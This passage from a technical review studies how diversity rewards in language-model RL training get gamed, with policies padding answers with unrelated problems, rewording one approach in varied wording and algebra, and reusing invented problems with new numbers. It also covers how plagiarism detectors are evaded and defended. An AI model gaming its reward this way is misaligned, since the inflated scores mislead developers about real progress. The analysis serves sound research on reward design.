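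Whether the bonuses made matters worse is less clear. On the 3B model, DQO and DIVER-ED kept slightly more coverage than GRPO, and DIVER-TD kept less. Lee and colleagues repeated the 3B runs with three random seeds and got averages of 1.707 for GRPO, 1.690 for DQO, 1.613 for DIVER-TD and 1.753 for DIVER-ED. Runs of the same method typically varied by about 0.1, so none of these differences means much. DIVER-TD's low score in the table also depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 grouped the solutions instead of GPT-5.2, DIVER-TD scored 1.756, close to GRPO's 1.791.

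The bonuses look worse at 7B, where all three methods fall between 0.19 and 0.25 below GRPO, roughly twice the usual variation between the 3B runs. But each 7B result comes from a single run, and nobody has shown that 7B runs vary by the same amount. The safest reading is that the bonuses didn't stop either model from losing approaches and may have made the 7B model lose more.

Even with longer training, DIVER-TD and DQO achieved little or no more coverage than GRPO. After 200 steps on the 3B model, coverage was 1.450 with GRPO, 1.453 with DIVER-TD and 1.587 with DQO. DQO's small advantage came with much lower single-attempt accuracy, 25.9% compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

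#### Where the higher difference score came from

DIVER-TD's textual score rose between steps 25 and 100. Lee and colleagues split the gain by whether pairs of solutions shared an approach, and found that 80.6% of it came from same-approach pairs becoming more different in wording. If the policy had raised its score by using more approaches, the gain would have come from an increase in the share of different-approach pairs.

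The 80.6% figure doesn't show by itself that training singled out same-approach pairs for rewording. If a policy rewords all its answers to the same degree, same-approach pairs will contribute in proportion to their number. The figure would be evidence of singling out only if these pairs made up clearly less than 80.6% of the total, and the paper's description of the calculation doesn't give their share.

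The coverage scores don't settle it either. A cov@16 of about 1.5 could come from a policy that uses one approach on half the problems and splits its answers evenly between two on the other half, in which case 75% of pairs share an approach. It could also come from a policy that uses a second approach 4.5% of the time on every problem, in which case 91% of pairs do. The 80.6% figure lies between the two, so it may be just what uniform rewording would produce.

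The test on equations avoids this difficulty because it keeps the mix of approaches fixed. Lee and colleagues compared sets of four solutions that all used one approach with sets containing two solutions from each of two approaches. Under DIVER-ED, the share of distinct equations rose sharply in the single-approach sets and stayed fairly stable in the mixed ones. The policy was writing the same argument with more varied algebra, but the count doesn't show whether it rearranged equations, renamed variables or added extra lines.

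#### A flawed bonus can still improve accuracy

Both versions of DIVER have a higher pass@32 than GRPO in the 3B columns of the table. Across three seeds, DIVER-TD kept its lead, averaging 66.5 against GRPO's 65.1, but DIVER-ED's lead nearly disappeared, with an average of 65.2. On single attempts, DIVER-ED averaged 29.3% against GRPO's 28.4%. These gains are small, but they came without any detectable increase in the variety of approaches.

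Hu and colleagues report larger gains. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained using DIVER with both bonuses averaged 43.1 across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7 when trained using a variant of GRPO designed to explore more. They attribute the improvement to a wider range of reasoning. To support this, they had another language model rank the responses of several trained models, and DIVER came first 76.4% of the time. They conclude that their measures capture more than surface variation.

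The ranking doesn't show that, because it was based on completeness, logical consistency, relevance and efficiency, which all describe the quality of a single answer. A policy could come first on all four while solving each problem in only one way. The accuracy gains are real, but they could have causes other than new approaches. For example, the bonus supplies a learning signal when every rollout in a group is correct, and it may keep the policy from settling too early on one exact sequence of words.

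Another experiment by Lee and colleagues gives some idea of what a policy loses when it varies only the presentation. They fine-tuned two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on responses that each contained three correct solutions to one problem. In one copy's training data, the three solutions used different approaches, while in the other's they used the same approach, written as numbered steps, as compact equations and as a long explanation. They trained both copies only to imitate these examples, with no diversity reward.

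On olympiad problems, the copy trained on approaches got 67.6% of its solutions right, compared with 55.5% for the copy trained on formats. The approach-trained copy solved 69.8% of problems at least once, compared with 65.8%. The two were almost equal when asked for a single solution, so the difference came from the extra attempts. The result was weaker on the AIME, a harder American competition, where the copy trained on formats solved slightly more problems at least once.

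The benefit also depended on whether the model could carry out the alternative approaches. Training on approaches added 11.7 percentage points on problems where it could. On 30 problems where it could not, the gain was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

### Old problems in new settings

The same thing can happen when a policy writes questions instead of answers. In R-Zero, a self-play system, one copy of a language model, the Challenger, invents mathematics problems and another, the Solver, learns from them. The Challenger gets the highest reward for problems on which about half of the Solver's attempts agree, because those should be neither too easy nor too hard. To discourage repetition, R-Zero groups the questions in each batch by BLEU, a measure of shared n-grams, and subtracts from each question's reward the fraction of the batch that is in its group. In a batch of 128,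 a question with 15 near-copies would lose 16/128, or 0.125.

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, February 2026) reported that this penalty fell steadily during training, which would suggest more varied questions, but other measures showed the questions becoming more alike. GPT-4o compared each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier iterations, and the share it labelled duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. Questions from the same iteration also became more alike in the procedures needed to solve them.

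Their examples include three questions that ask how many ways one can arrange the letters of MATHEMATICS with no two vowels adjacent. Three others, which differ only in their numbers, ask for the smallest n such that n, n + 1 and n + 2 are divisible by three given numbers. Two more are about painting a row of houses so that neighbours have different colours, one with 10 houses and 3 colours and the other with 20 houses and 10 colours. The formula k(k − 1)ⁿ⁻¹, for n houses and k colours, answers both.

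The MATHEMATICS questions are a weak example of rewording that BLEU fails to catch, though Li and colleagues present them as one. Two of the three share an unbroken run of 14 words, and BLEU would register much of that overlap. A simpler explanation for the repetition is that the questions came from different iterations, while the penalty compares questions only within a batch, so even an exact copy of a question from an earlier iteration would not be penalized for matching it. The painted houses are a better example, since the story and the numbers change while the solution stays the same.

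The 84% figure also needs some caution. GPT-4o was told to call two problems duplicates if they used the same core technique, such as the quadratic formula, and to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt. Many pages of an ordinary textbook would contain duplicates by that standard. The archive of earlier questions also grows with each iteration, so a close match becomes easier to find even if the Challenger doesn't change. But Li and colleagues' modified system had a growing archive too, and that system's duplicate rate fell from 59% to 53%. The upward trend for R-Zero is therefore probably real, even if 84% is too high.

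Meanwhile, the 4-billion-parameter Solver's average across seven mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 after the third iteration to 42.9 after the fifth, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6. An 8-billion-parameter version fell only from 54.7 to 53.1. Repetition probably caused some of the decline, because when Li and colleagues removed either of their two remedies for repetition from their own system, its final average dropped by two to three points. Another possible cause is that the Solver learns from its own majority answers, which can reinforce its mistakes.

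It's harder to show that the penalty caused the rewording. That would require training a Challenger without any penalty and checking whether it reworded its problems less, and the published ablations don't include that comparison. On the evidence available, R-Zero's score failed to detect repetition, and it may or may not have encouraged the Challenger to reword repeated problems.

### Creative writing

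In creative writing, a diversity reward can work much better. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on creative prompts, rewarding each response by its quality times its average embedding distance from the other responses in its group. They then sampled 64 responses to each of 100 prompts and used a separately trained classifier to count the meaningfully different ones. The count rose from 18.1 for the untrained model to 37.1, while quality fell from 90.5 to 87.5 out of 100. They used this method as a baseline for one of their own, so they had no reason to exaggerate its results.

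In story writing, an embedding-based reward doubled the number of distinct responses, whereas similar rewards added no detectable approaches in mathematics. This is probably because a new story idea, unlike a new approach to a mathematics problem, is usually about as acceptable as the old one. The response with the larger embedding distance then earns more reward, and a different story is often further from the original than a reworded one.

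The result changed when Albalak and colleagues added a novelty reward for distance from the original model's responses. Average distance within the set of responses rose further, from 26.0 to 34.0 on a scale of 100, but the number of distinct responses fell to 33.4 and quality fell to 77.3. The fall in distinct responses was within the margin of error, but it was much clearer when they increased the training group from 8 responses per prompt to 64. Distance from the original responses rose from 25.6 to 33.5, while the number of distinct responses fell to 24.5 and quality to 69.1. Average distance between the new responses also fell, so they had moved away from the original responses together.

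A fixed set of old outputs makes this possible, because one unusual style keeps earning a novelty reward even after every rollout has adopted it. Albalak and colleagues' examples suggest what such a style can look like. Asked to describe the first thing a time traveller notices, the original model writes a lush paragraph, the model trained on embedding distance writes a single terse line, and a model trained with a learned sameness classifier writes a long, heavily formatted list. Both trained models' styles appeared across the prompts.

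Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, tested how rewarding embedding distance affects particular features of a story. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on fiction, then applied reinforcement learning with cosine distance as the diversity reward. A language model labelled each story's genre, tone and style (mainly descriptive, action-focused or dialogue-heavy). The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how evenly ten stories for the same prompt spread across the available labels.

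| Measure | Before the distance reward | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance | 0.174 | 0.230 |
| Genre spread | 0.413 | 0.546 |
| Tone spread | 0.532 | 0.360 |
| Style spread | 0.546 | 0.237 |

The stories became more varied in genre but much less varied in tone and style. A mystery and a romance are different stories, so this isn't reworded repetition. But a developer looking only at the single distance score in the first row would have missed the large loss of variety in tone and style, which the researchers cared about.

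Human readers didn't agree with the distance score either. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos compared three trained models on 30 prompts. Three people rated each set of five stories from 1 to 5 for diversity and quality. The model with the highest cosine distance, 0.236, had learned from pairs of better and worse stories, weighted by how different they were. People gave it 2.95 for diversity and 1.79 for quality, and in the automatic tests fewer than 2% of its stories were complete. The researchers' own model, trained for variety in genre, tone, style and names, had a slightly lower distance of 0.226 but scored 3.87 for diversity and 4.02 for quality. The researchers acknowledge that readers may be reluctant to call a set of broken stories diverse, but even then, the distance score rewards stories that readers don't want.

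### How the predictions fared

DQO's padding is the clearest case of exploitation, because the additions served only to raise the score and changed to fit the new score when the developers revised it. DIVER's reworded solutions also raised its score without adding approaches, although most of the loss of approaches would have happened under GRPO anyway. The table compares this evidence with the five evasions inferred from plagiarism cases.

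| Predicted evasion | Evidence from training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming | R-Zero's Challenger reused problems with new numbers and settings | Seen in questions, but not shown to result from the penalty |
| Reordering | These experiments didn't measure it | Untested |
| Insertion | DQO's policy appended unrelated problems; answers grew longer when DIVER rewarded wrong ones | Confirmed |
| Restructuring | DIVER-ED's policy varied its equations within one approach | Probable, though added or renamed equations could explain part of it |
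| Rewriting | DIVER-TD's textual score rose mainly through differences between same-approach solutions | Confirmed in mathematics |

DQO's policy also put its padding where predicted, at the end of the answer, when the detector was embedding-based. The prediction that a length limit would push a policy from padding to rewriting has less support. DQO's listed settings cap GSM8K answers at 256 tokens, but solutions to grade-school problems are short enough to leave room for a second problem. A limit probably has little effect unless it is close to the length of a normal answer.

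Creative writing is the main exception, because a new idea there is unlikely to be wrong. Programming is closer to mathematics, since a new algorithm can fail its tests. But none of these experiments trained a policy to write programs, even though the predictions were based largely on copied code.

The policies were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. A stronger policy should get more new approaches right, so exploring them should earn more reward. But it will also reliably solve more problems with the method it already knows, and rewording earns the most reward on those problems.

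## Choosing what to compare: standard forms, behaviour and solution procedure

Padding and rewording raised difference scores in those experiments because the detectors compared the text of the answers, or a vector that still reflected the wording. A developer can instead remove the differences that shouldn't count and compare what is left. JPlag already does a little of this by dropping names and comments. Newer plagiarism defences go further and put a program's structure into a standard form, which is called normalisation. A developer can also ignore the code and compare what programs do when they run, or compare the procedures that solve a problem.

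If the comparison removes too little detail, the policy can still earn reward by rewording, and if it removes too much, a new approach earns no reward. Turning every for loop into a while loop removes no important detail, but replacing every sorting routine with the word "sort" would make a slow algorithm and a fast one look the same.

### Deleting code that has no effect

*Detecting Automatic Software Plagiarism via Token Sequence Normalization* (Sağlam, Brödel and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defence against inserted and reordered statements. Its example is a program that prints the squares of the numbers from 1 to 10. On each pass through its loop, the program calculates a square, prints it and adds one to a counter. A disguised copy declares an unused variable called "debug" and adds to the counter before printing. The output is the same because the copy still calculates the square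 before it changes the counter.

The defence first labels each token with the variables that its statement reads and writes. It also marks statements as critical if they affect more than variables, as printing does. From these labels it builds a dependence graph, in which an arrow runs from each statement that sets a variable to every statement that uses it. It then deletes any statement that has no chain of arrows leading to a critical one. In the example, it deletes the "debug" line, which has no outgoing arrows, and keeps the line that calculates the square, which leads to the print statement.

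More arrows show which statements can't be swapped without affecting the result. The defence sorts the statements by their distance from the start of this graph and breaks ties by token type. Printing and adding to the counter are equally far from the start, so they always come out in the same order. Both programs now have identical tokens, and JPlag scores them as 100% similar.

Sağlam and Schmid tested this defence against automatic insertion, both alone and combined with match merging, which is explained below. The table shows the median similarity between the copies and their sources.

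| Assignment | No defence | Normalisation | Match merging | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph search (Java) | 10.6% | 100.0% | 35.1% | 100.0% |
| Minimum spanning tree (Java) | 19.6% | 99.7% | 58.1% | 99.7% |
| Tic-tac-toe (Java) | 5.3% | 99.5% | 22.4% | 99.5% |
| Board game (Java) | 18.7% | 97.2% | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Homework 1 (C++) | 19.5% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 74.1% |
| Homework 5 (C++) | 19.2% | 38.6% | 40.9% | 74.6% |

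Normalisation almost completely undid the insertions in Java, but not in C++. The programming language may not be the reason, because Sağlam and Schmid also used different tools to make the copies. Their Java tool inserted statements everywhere it could, while the C++ copies came from Mossad, which stops once the similarity score is low enough. The amount of inserted code probably doesn't explain the difference, since normalisation worked better against the more thorough tool.

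A general weakness of normalisation is that it deletes only code that automatic analysis can prove useless. Maisch and colleagues point out that a condition can always be true when a program runs, yet be too complicated for the analysis to recognise as always true. Code that writes to an error log would probably survive too, because it affects more than variables, even though a verifier that reads only the program's main output would ignore it.

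Compiling the programs before comparing them could remove more superficial differences. An optimising compiler would remove all of Mossad's changes, for example, because Mossad confirms that its changes are harmless by checking that they leave the compiled file the same. Plagiarism researchers have a reason to avoid compiling because, as Sağlam and colleagues explain, a misconduct investigation has to rest on the student's original code, including any odd features that the disguise left behind. A diversity reward doesn't need to justify an accusation, so its developer can transform programs more freely.

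### Rewriting equivalent structures

Deleting useless statements doesn't help when every statement does something, so Nocte, a system by Maisch and colleagues, rewrites equivalent structures into a single version. It converts each program into a graph that combines its syntax, the order in which its parts run and the dependencies between them. It then applies 14 transformations, repeating each until it has nothing left to change.

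Six of the transformations delete elements that add little, such as empty methods. Four put single-use variables, constants and wrapped values back into the expressions that use them. Three choose one version of an equivalent structure, for example by turning every for loop into a while loop. The last moves a constant into the only class that uses it. Nocte also deletes useless statements and sorts independent ones before it passes tokens to JPlag.

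JPlag can score the two versions of the short square-root method discussed earlier at 0%, but once both become a while loop containing one print statement, their tokens are identical.

Maisch and colleagues tested Nocte on programs that another tool had automatically restructured. The copies' median similarity to their sources was 76 to 92 percentage points above the median for unrelated programs. Match merging produced a gap of only 23 to 39 points. (Sağlam and Schmid report 18 to 36 points for merging on the same four assignments.)

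These figures show how well Nocte reverses changes that its designers anticipated. The restructuring tool made only kinds of change that Nocte can handle, although the researchers built the two systems separately and with different technology. A student or a policy could make other kinds. The transformations are also written for Java, and Maisch and colleagues expect other languages to need their own.

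### Rejoining broken matches

*Mitigating Obfuscation Attacks on Software Plagiarism Detectors via Subsequence Merging*, by Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues, describes a method called subsequence match merging, which finds runs of matching tokens that a disguise has broken up and rejoins them. It does this whatever caused the break, so it doesn't need a list of disguises.

In their example, a program collects numbers into a string and prints it. The copy adds an unused variable and uses a different kind of loop. Each version has nine tokens, and the two share runs of three, two and three tokens. With a minimum match length of four, JPlag discards all three runs, so the similarity is 0%.

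One extra token in the copy separates the first two runs. Merging ignores that token and joins them into a run of five, which gives a similarity of 2 × 5 / (9 + 8), or 58.8%. The remaining gap is a single token in the original. When merging ignores that token too, the remaining eight tokens in each program all match, and the similarity is 100%.

By default, the method merges two neighbouring runs if each has at least two tokens and no more than six tokens separate them. Sağlam, Niehues and colleagues chose these values by trying many combinations on real assignments. They also tested the method on changes with no particular pattern by replacing a random 25% of the tokens in each program. Merging raised the median similarity between these altered programs and their sources by 30 to 44 points.

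Merging does not distinguish gaps that contain padding from gaps that contain an important idea. For example, a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers by calling itself repeats the same work many times. Adding a few tokens to store and reuse each result makes the function much faster, and many programmers would call that a different algorithm. Merging could ignore those tokens as if they were padding. In a plagiarism check, a person can inspect the pair and correct the mistake, but a novelty reward would give the policy no credit for the improvement.

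### Rewriting by a language model

None of these defences clearly separated GPT-4's rewritten programs from unrelated ones. Maisch and colleagues measured the improvement on a scale where 0 means a defence made no overall difference to the scores and 1 means every score with it was higher than every score without it. Nocte reached at least 0.96 on every assignment against automatic restructuring, but at most 0.09 against GPT-4. Merging reached at most 0.20 against GPT-4.

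In Sağlam and Schmid's tests, merging raised the median similarity of GPT-4's copies by 3 to 19 points. Normalisation alone changed little, and on one C++ assignment it lowered the median by five points.

Maisch and colleagues examined the rewritten programs and found changes that Nocte doesn't cover, including different loops, library functions and algorithms. Nocte's developers could add rules for loops, but they consider new algorithms outside its scope. A diversity reward should treat a new algorithm as a real difference, so a failure in a plagiarism test may be the right result for a reward. The published scores don't separate GPT-4's new algorithms from its cosmetic changes, so it isn't clear how much of the failure would also be a failure for a diversity reward.

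Still, converting answers to a standard form removes only the kinds of change it was designed to remove, and a policy is a language model that can make many kinds of change at once. If one kind of rewording stopped earning novelty rewards, training would probably reinforce another.

One objection is that GPT-4 disguised copied programs less reliably than automatic editing did. Its copies usually stayed more similar to their sources, and Sağlam and Schmid couldn't get a valid rewrite of three longer programs in more than 50 attempts. A student who relied on GPT-4 would have taken a considerable risk.

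Unreliability is less of an obstacle in training. If only a quarter of a policy's rewordings are both correct and different enough to earn a large bonus, a group of eight rollouts still has a 90% chance of containing at least one, and training makes that kind of rewording more common. Moumoula and colleagues' 2026 tests of coding agents also suggest that newer models evade token-based detectors much more consistently than GPT-4 did.

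### Programs that nobody disguised

A good plagiarism defence should barely change the similarity scores of unrelated programs, because raising them could lead to false accusations. The defences did well by that standard. In Sağlam and Schmid's tests, normalisation changed the median similarity of unrelated programs by between −1.2 and +0.3 points, and merging raised it by 0.8 to 6.6 points. Maisch and colleagues found that Nocte's effect on unrelated programs was negligible on two assignments and small on the other two.

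These small effects are a problem for a diversity reward. For the independent programs that all used Prim's algorithm, normalisation and merging together raised the median similarity from 0% to only about 7%. A reward of one minus similarity would therefore still be about 0.93 for a typical pair.

The defences look for what is left of a shared source text, but rollouts written separately from the same prompt have no shared source. Normalisation can reduce the reward for padding and other listed changes, but it can't establish that two programs use the same approach.

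### Making evasion longer

Normalisation can still make evasion slower and the resulting programs longer. Sağlam and Schmid ran Mossad on ten C++ programs from each of two assignments until the defended version of JPlag reported 25% similarity. With both defences on, the median running time rose from 24 to 110 minutes on one assignment and from 48 to 190 minutes on the other. The typical program grew by 317% and 331% respectively, compared with roughly doubling in length without defences. The largest increase was 1,193%.

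Unrelated programs in these assignments were typically 10% to 15% similar, so copies would have needed even more padding to blend in with them.

Extra search time would do little to stop a policy, because training already runs for many updates and the policy keeps what it learns. Extra length is more useful to a developer, who can limit it. Suppose training cuts answers off at three times their normal length. A program that has doubled in length would fit within the limit, but one that has grown by 317% would be more than four times its original length and would be cut off. Normalisation can therefore make a loose length limit effective against padding. However, a policy may need less padding than Mossad, because Mossad places its insertions at random.

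Normalising programs is also fast enough for training. Sağlam and colleagues found that token sequence normalisation added less than a second to JPlag's running time for 626 tic-tac-toe programs and almost 200,000 comparisons. Nocte is slower, taking 3 minutes and 44 seconds on a laptop to process 845 programs for the same assignment, or about a quarter of a second each.

### Comparing solution procedures

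Mathematics problems in ordinary language have no tokens for loops or assignments, but a model can translate them into code. R-Diverse, the self-play system by Li and colleagues, does this to stop its question-writing model from repeating problems with new stories and numbers. Its skill-aware measure compares programs that solve the questions instead of comparing the questions' wording.

Li and colleagues first have a separate 7-billion-parameter coding model write a Python function that solves the question. They instruct the model to express the underlying mathematical relations and to replace things such as apples with variables such as x and y. They run it at a temperature of 0, which removes random variation in its word choices. The functions can still differ in their constants and small details of syntax, so Li and colleagues compare them by embedding similarity rather than as text.

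The two house-painting problems described earlier show why this should help. Both could be written as the same function of the number of houses and colours, so the penalty for repetition would be high even though their numbers differ.

Li and colleagues removed parts of the measure to see how much each contributed. The scores are the 4-billion-parameter Solver's averages on the same seven mathematics benchmarks as before.

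| Version of R-Diverse | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 52.59 | |
| Without the skill-aware measure | 50.50 | −2.09 |
| Without the translation into code | 50.79 | −1.80 |
| Without the comparison of embeddings | 51.05 | −1.54 |

The translation and the embeddings helped much more together than alone. Compared with having no skill-aware measure, embeddings without translation gained 0.29 points, translation without embeddings gained 0.55, and the two together gained 2.09. Code may still vary too much on the surface for a simple text comparison, while an embedding of the original question still reflects the story.

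These gains are modest, and scores on individual benchmarks can change by more. Between the third and fifth iterations of the 8-billion-parameter model, the score on one competition fell by 5.5 points while the overall average rose. The ablation also measures accuracy, which is only indirect evidence that the questions required more varied procedures. Li and colleagues report that the questions became less repetitive, but most of their measures of repetition use the same code embeddings that set the penalty. Their repetition results also compare complete systems.

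Using this method on answers would be harder. A question doesn't specify a procedure, so the coding model can choose one, but an answer already contains a procedure that the translation has to preserve. Given two solutions for the minimum of x² − 6x + 14, one by completing the square and one by calculus, the coding model may write the same short formula for both. The policy would then get no credit for using a different approach.

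A developer could instruct the translator to follow each step of the answer, but a very literal translation would bring back the differences the method is supposed to remove. It would be worth checking such a translator on pairs of solutions whose approaches are already known before using it. Li and colleagues also warn that the measure may not work in areas that are hard to express as code.

### Comparing what programs do

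Running programs avoids many of these problems. A detector can run every program on the same inputs and group those whose outputs match. Renaming, unused code and different loops don't affect the grouping.

For many programming tasks, however, this comparison is useless as a diversity reward. If a task has one correct output for each input, every correct program belongs to the same group, so only wrong programs could earn a bonus for being different. Rewarding varied wrong answers reduced accuracy in Hu and colleagues' experiments.

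Output comparison is more useful when a task has many acceptable outputs. FunSearch, described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), works on such problems. A language model proposes programs, and the system runs each one on a set of inputs and scores the results. It then includes high-scoring programs in later prompts as examples to improve on. In one task, a program must pack items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible.

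FunSearch's starting program for this task chooses the bin that will have the least space left. It scores each bin as minus the leftover space and picks the highest score. A program that doubled all these scores would look different and return different numbers, but it would choose the same bins. The developer therefore has to decide which behaviour to compare. Comparing the returned numbers would reward the doubling, and comparing the finished packings would avoid this. Comparing only the number of bins used would miss real differences, because two quite different packings can use the same number.

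Romera-Paredes and colleagues encourage variety by dividing the programs into populations, called islands, that develop independently. The system periodically discards the programs in the worst half of the islands and restarts each of those islands with a copy of a top program from a surviving island. This maintains several searches at once without rewarding programs for being different.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) is a similar program-search system, but it checks for novelty by comparing code instead of behaviour. It uses an encoder to compare each proposed program with the others on its island. If the highest similarity is above 0.95, a language model judges whether the proposal is meaningfully different. This check happens before the program runs, so it can avoid testing near-duplicates.

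Lange and colleagues tested the filter on the problem of fitting 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Rejecting programs by embedding similarity substantially improved the search, while adding the language model's judgement helped only slightly. They conclude that embedding similarity is already an effective stand-in for novelty.

That conclusion may not carry over to a reward. ShinkaEvolve doesn't train its language models to pass the filter, so nothing reinforces edits that push the similarity just below 0.95. The filter also did not guarantee new algorithms. When ShinkaEvolve started from strong solutions to programming-contest problems, it raised their scores by about 2.3% on average, but its changes stayed close to the original algorithms.

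#### Different algorithms with the same output

Two programs can sort a list in very different ways and return the same result. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbouring items that are in the wrong order. Merge sort splits the list, sorts the parts and combines them. A detector that compared only outputs would treat these as the same program. To tell them apart, it would need information about what happens during the run.

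One option is to compare how many steps each program takes. On a list of 1,000 items, a simple bubble sort makes 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort needs fewer than 10,000. The detector should measure how the number of steps grows with longer lists, because a single count can change for trivial reasons. Even then, a policy could add a pointless loop to make a familiar algorithm look slower. Deleting useless code before measuring would prevent the simplest versions of this trick.

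Running time also can't separate algorithms that are about equally fast, such as merge sort and heap sort. An execution trace, a record of the steps a program takes, could distinguish them by showing which items they compare. But the trace would also change if a program processed the same list from right to left. Traces therefore need a standard form too, and the developer again has to decide which differences should count.

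The shared inputs should include only those for which the task defines the output. A program that finds the largest number in a list, for example, might return 0, −1 or an error when the list is empty. If the task doesn't specify which, a policy could earn a bonus by varying this response while using the same algorithm.

In a mathematics answer, the final result corresponds to a program's output and the intermediate results correspond to its trace. If a detector treats x and t as the same variable, all four reworded solutions in the first section have the intermediate result (x − 3)² + 5, while the calculus solution has 2x − 6 = 0. Comparing intermediate results would group these solutions correctly, but it could still make mistakes, because a policy can add an unnecessary calculation or skip a step, and different approaches can share a result. For example, the calculus and symmetry arguments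 both find x = 3.

### Matching the comparison to the task

An essay has no standard form, because changing the order, emphasis or examples can change the argument. Two essays in favour of charging drivers to enter a city might use the same reasons in different words, or one might be about air quality and the other about paying for buses. A detector could reduce each essay to its main claim and supporting reasons, but a person or a model would have to identify these and judge whether they match, and no compiler or dependence graph can check that judgement.

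The table gives a reasonable starting point for several kinds of task. Except for the measure that R-Diverse uses for invented problems, these suggestions are inferences from the evidence above, and a developer should test them before training.

| Task | What to compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Programs with one correct output | Normalised code, together with how the cost grows or a simplified trace | Independently written versions of one algorithm can still look different |
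| Programs with many acceptable outputs, such as packing or scheduling | Outputs on shared inputs | Different algorithms can produce the same output |
| Mathematics solutions | Intermediate results after standardising the variables, or code that follows the solution's steps | Extra steps can look like a new approach, and translation can erase a real one |
| Mathematics problems that a model invents | Anonymised code that solves each problem | The coding model may choose an unsuitable procedure |
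| Short recommendations, such as a city to visit | The recommended item, with alternative names treated as the same | Ignores differences in the reasons given |
| Stories | Chosen features such as plot, genre, tone and style | Misses features that the developer didn't choose |
| Essays | The main claim and supporting reasons, as a person or model identifies them | No standard form exists, so the result depends on judgement |
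| Factual questions with one answer | Nothing, because variety has no value here | Any diversity reward would pay for rewording |

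## Using a language model to judge whether two answers differ

When answers have no standard form, as with essays, someone has to read them to decide whether they differ. A language model can do this during training. The policy samples several rollouts for a prompt, the language model groups them by approach, and rollouts in small groups get higher rewards than those in large ones. If the grouping is correct, a reworded copy of a common solution goes into the same large group as the original, so rewording doesn't increase its reward.

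An in-loop judge is a model used during training to decide whether two answers are the same, which determines the policy's reward. A held-out judge is a separate model that evaluates the trained policy and was never used to compute its reward.

### Two ways to pay for rare approaches

DARLING, the method of Li and colleagues that multiplies quality by difference, relies on a small classifier trained to decide whether two responses are equivalent. Suppose a rollout belongs to a group of n equivalent rollouts, counting itself, out of N in total. Then

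difference = (N − n) / (N − 1)

Suppose a policy writes eight correct solutions for the minimum of x² − 6x + 14, six by completing the square and two by setting the derivative to zero. Each of the six differs from two of the other seven solutions and earns 2/7, or 0.29. Each of the two differs from six of the other seven and earns 6/7, or 0.86. DARLING subtracts the mean reward of 0.43 and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −0.14 and +0.43. Training therefore shifts probability towards the derivative method, even though all eight answers are correct.

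Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, leave the reward alone and change the advantage instead. Their method, uniqueness-aware reinforcement learning, uses

advantage = GRPO advantage / n^α

where α lies between 0 and 1, and 0 gives ordinary GRPO. Suppose α is 1, seven of eight rollouts complete the square, two of those seven make a mistake, and the eighth uses the derivative correctly. GRPO would give each correct answer +0.58. Here the derivative keeps all of that, while each correct answer in the group of seven gets +0.08.

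On problems that the known method always solves, the formula can penalize a new method but never reward it. If all eight rollouts are correct, every GRPO advantage is zero, and dividing zero leaves it unchanged. So if seven rollouts complete the square correctly and the eighth tries a new method, the eighth gains nothing by succeeding. If it fails, it gets the full −2.65, because no other rollout shares its method. Rewording gains nothing on these problems either, which is a real advantage of the formula, since rewording gains the most from an added bonus on such problems. Hu, Wang and colleagues trained on the harder levels of a competition dataset, where groups of rollouts more often mix right and wrong answers.

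Hu, Wang and colleagues use a larger model from the policy's own family as the judge, such as Qwen2.5-72B for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy. The judge reads all the rollouts for a problem at once. They say they instruct it to ignore variable names, algebraic rearrangement and verbosity, but the mathematics prompt they print is vaguer, with instructions to use "strictly high-level" criteria and not to count differences in sub-steps or implementation details.

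### The reported gains

On NoveltyBench, DARLING slightly raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's count of distinct answers from 5.28 to 5.49, while GRPO cut it to 2.08. A 70-billion-parameter version started at 2.95 and ended at 2.31 with GRPO and 4.26 with DARLING. Quality also rose, according to GPT-4o's comparisons.

For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained a separate classifier on pairs of solutions labelled by Llama-3.3-70B. Using its judgments as a reward, a 4-billion-parameter policy beat GRPO across four competitions by 3.5 percentage points on single attempts and 7.6 points with 128 attempts per problem. A 14-billion-parameter policy led by 1.9 and 10.2 points. The classifier was harder to game than an n-gram count. When Li and colleagues rewarded unique four-word runs instead, the 4-billion-parameter policy often switched to another language or remarked on how hard the problem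 was, and its single-attempt accuracy fell slightly below GRPO's.

In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asks for a single shop that sells leather wallets and says that no reasoning is needed. Before training, the 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of the reasoning that the user had declined. Three shops are an improvement on one, but Li and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because they give different reasons. They report that the trained models also vary the explanation when repeating a random number or an animal. A developer who wanted different shops would consider the second Bellroy answer a rewording of the first.

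Albalak and colleagues later trained their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with DARLING. The number of distinct responses among 64 per prompt rose from 18.1 to 20.5, well within the margin of error, and average embedding distance fell from 12.3 to 11.7. They didn't train a model on quality alone for comparison, so DARLING may still have prevented a loss of diversity. When they added a novelty reward, distinct responses rose to 28.1, but the typical response also grew from 261 to 410 tokens, and the share containing a list rose from 43% to 86%. They attribute much of the difference between that model's answers and its old ones to style.

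Uniqueness-aware training showed its clearest gains in mathematics. Hu, Wang and colleagues plotted the chance of at least one correct answer against the number of attempts and reported the curve's average height. On AIME problems with up to 64 attempts, this average was 0.160 for their 7-billion-parameter policy, 0.116 for GRPO and 0.131 for the model before training. In physics and medicine, the lead over GRPO was under 0.01.

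### Calibrating a judge against people

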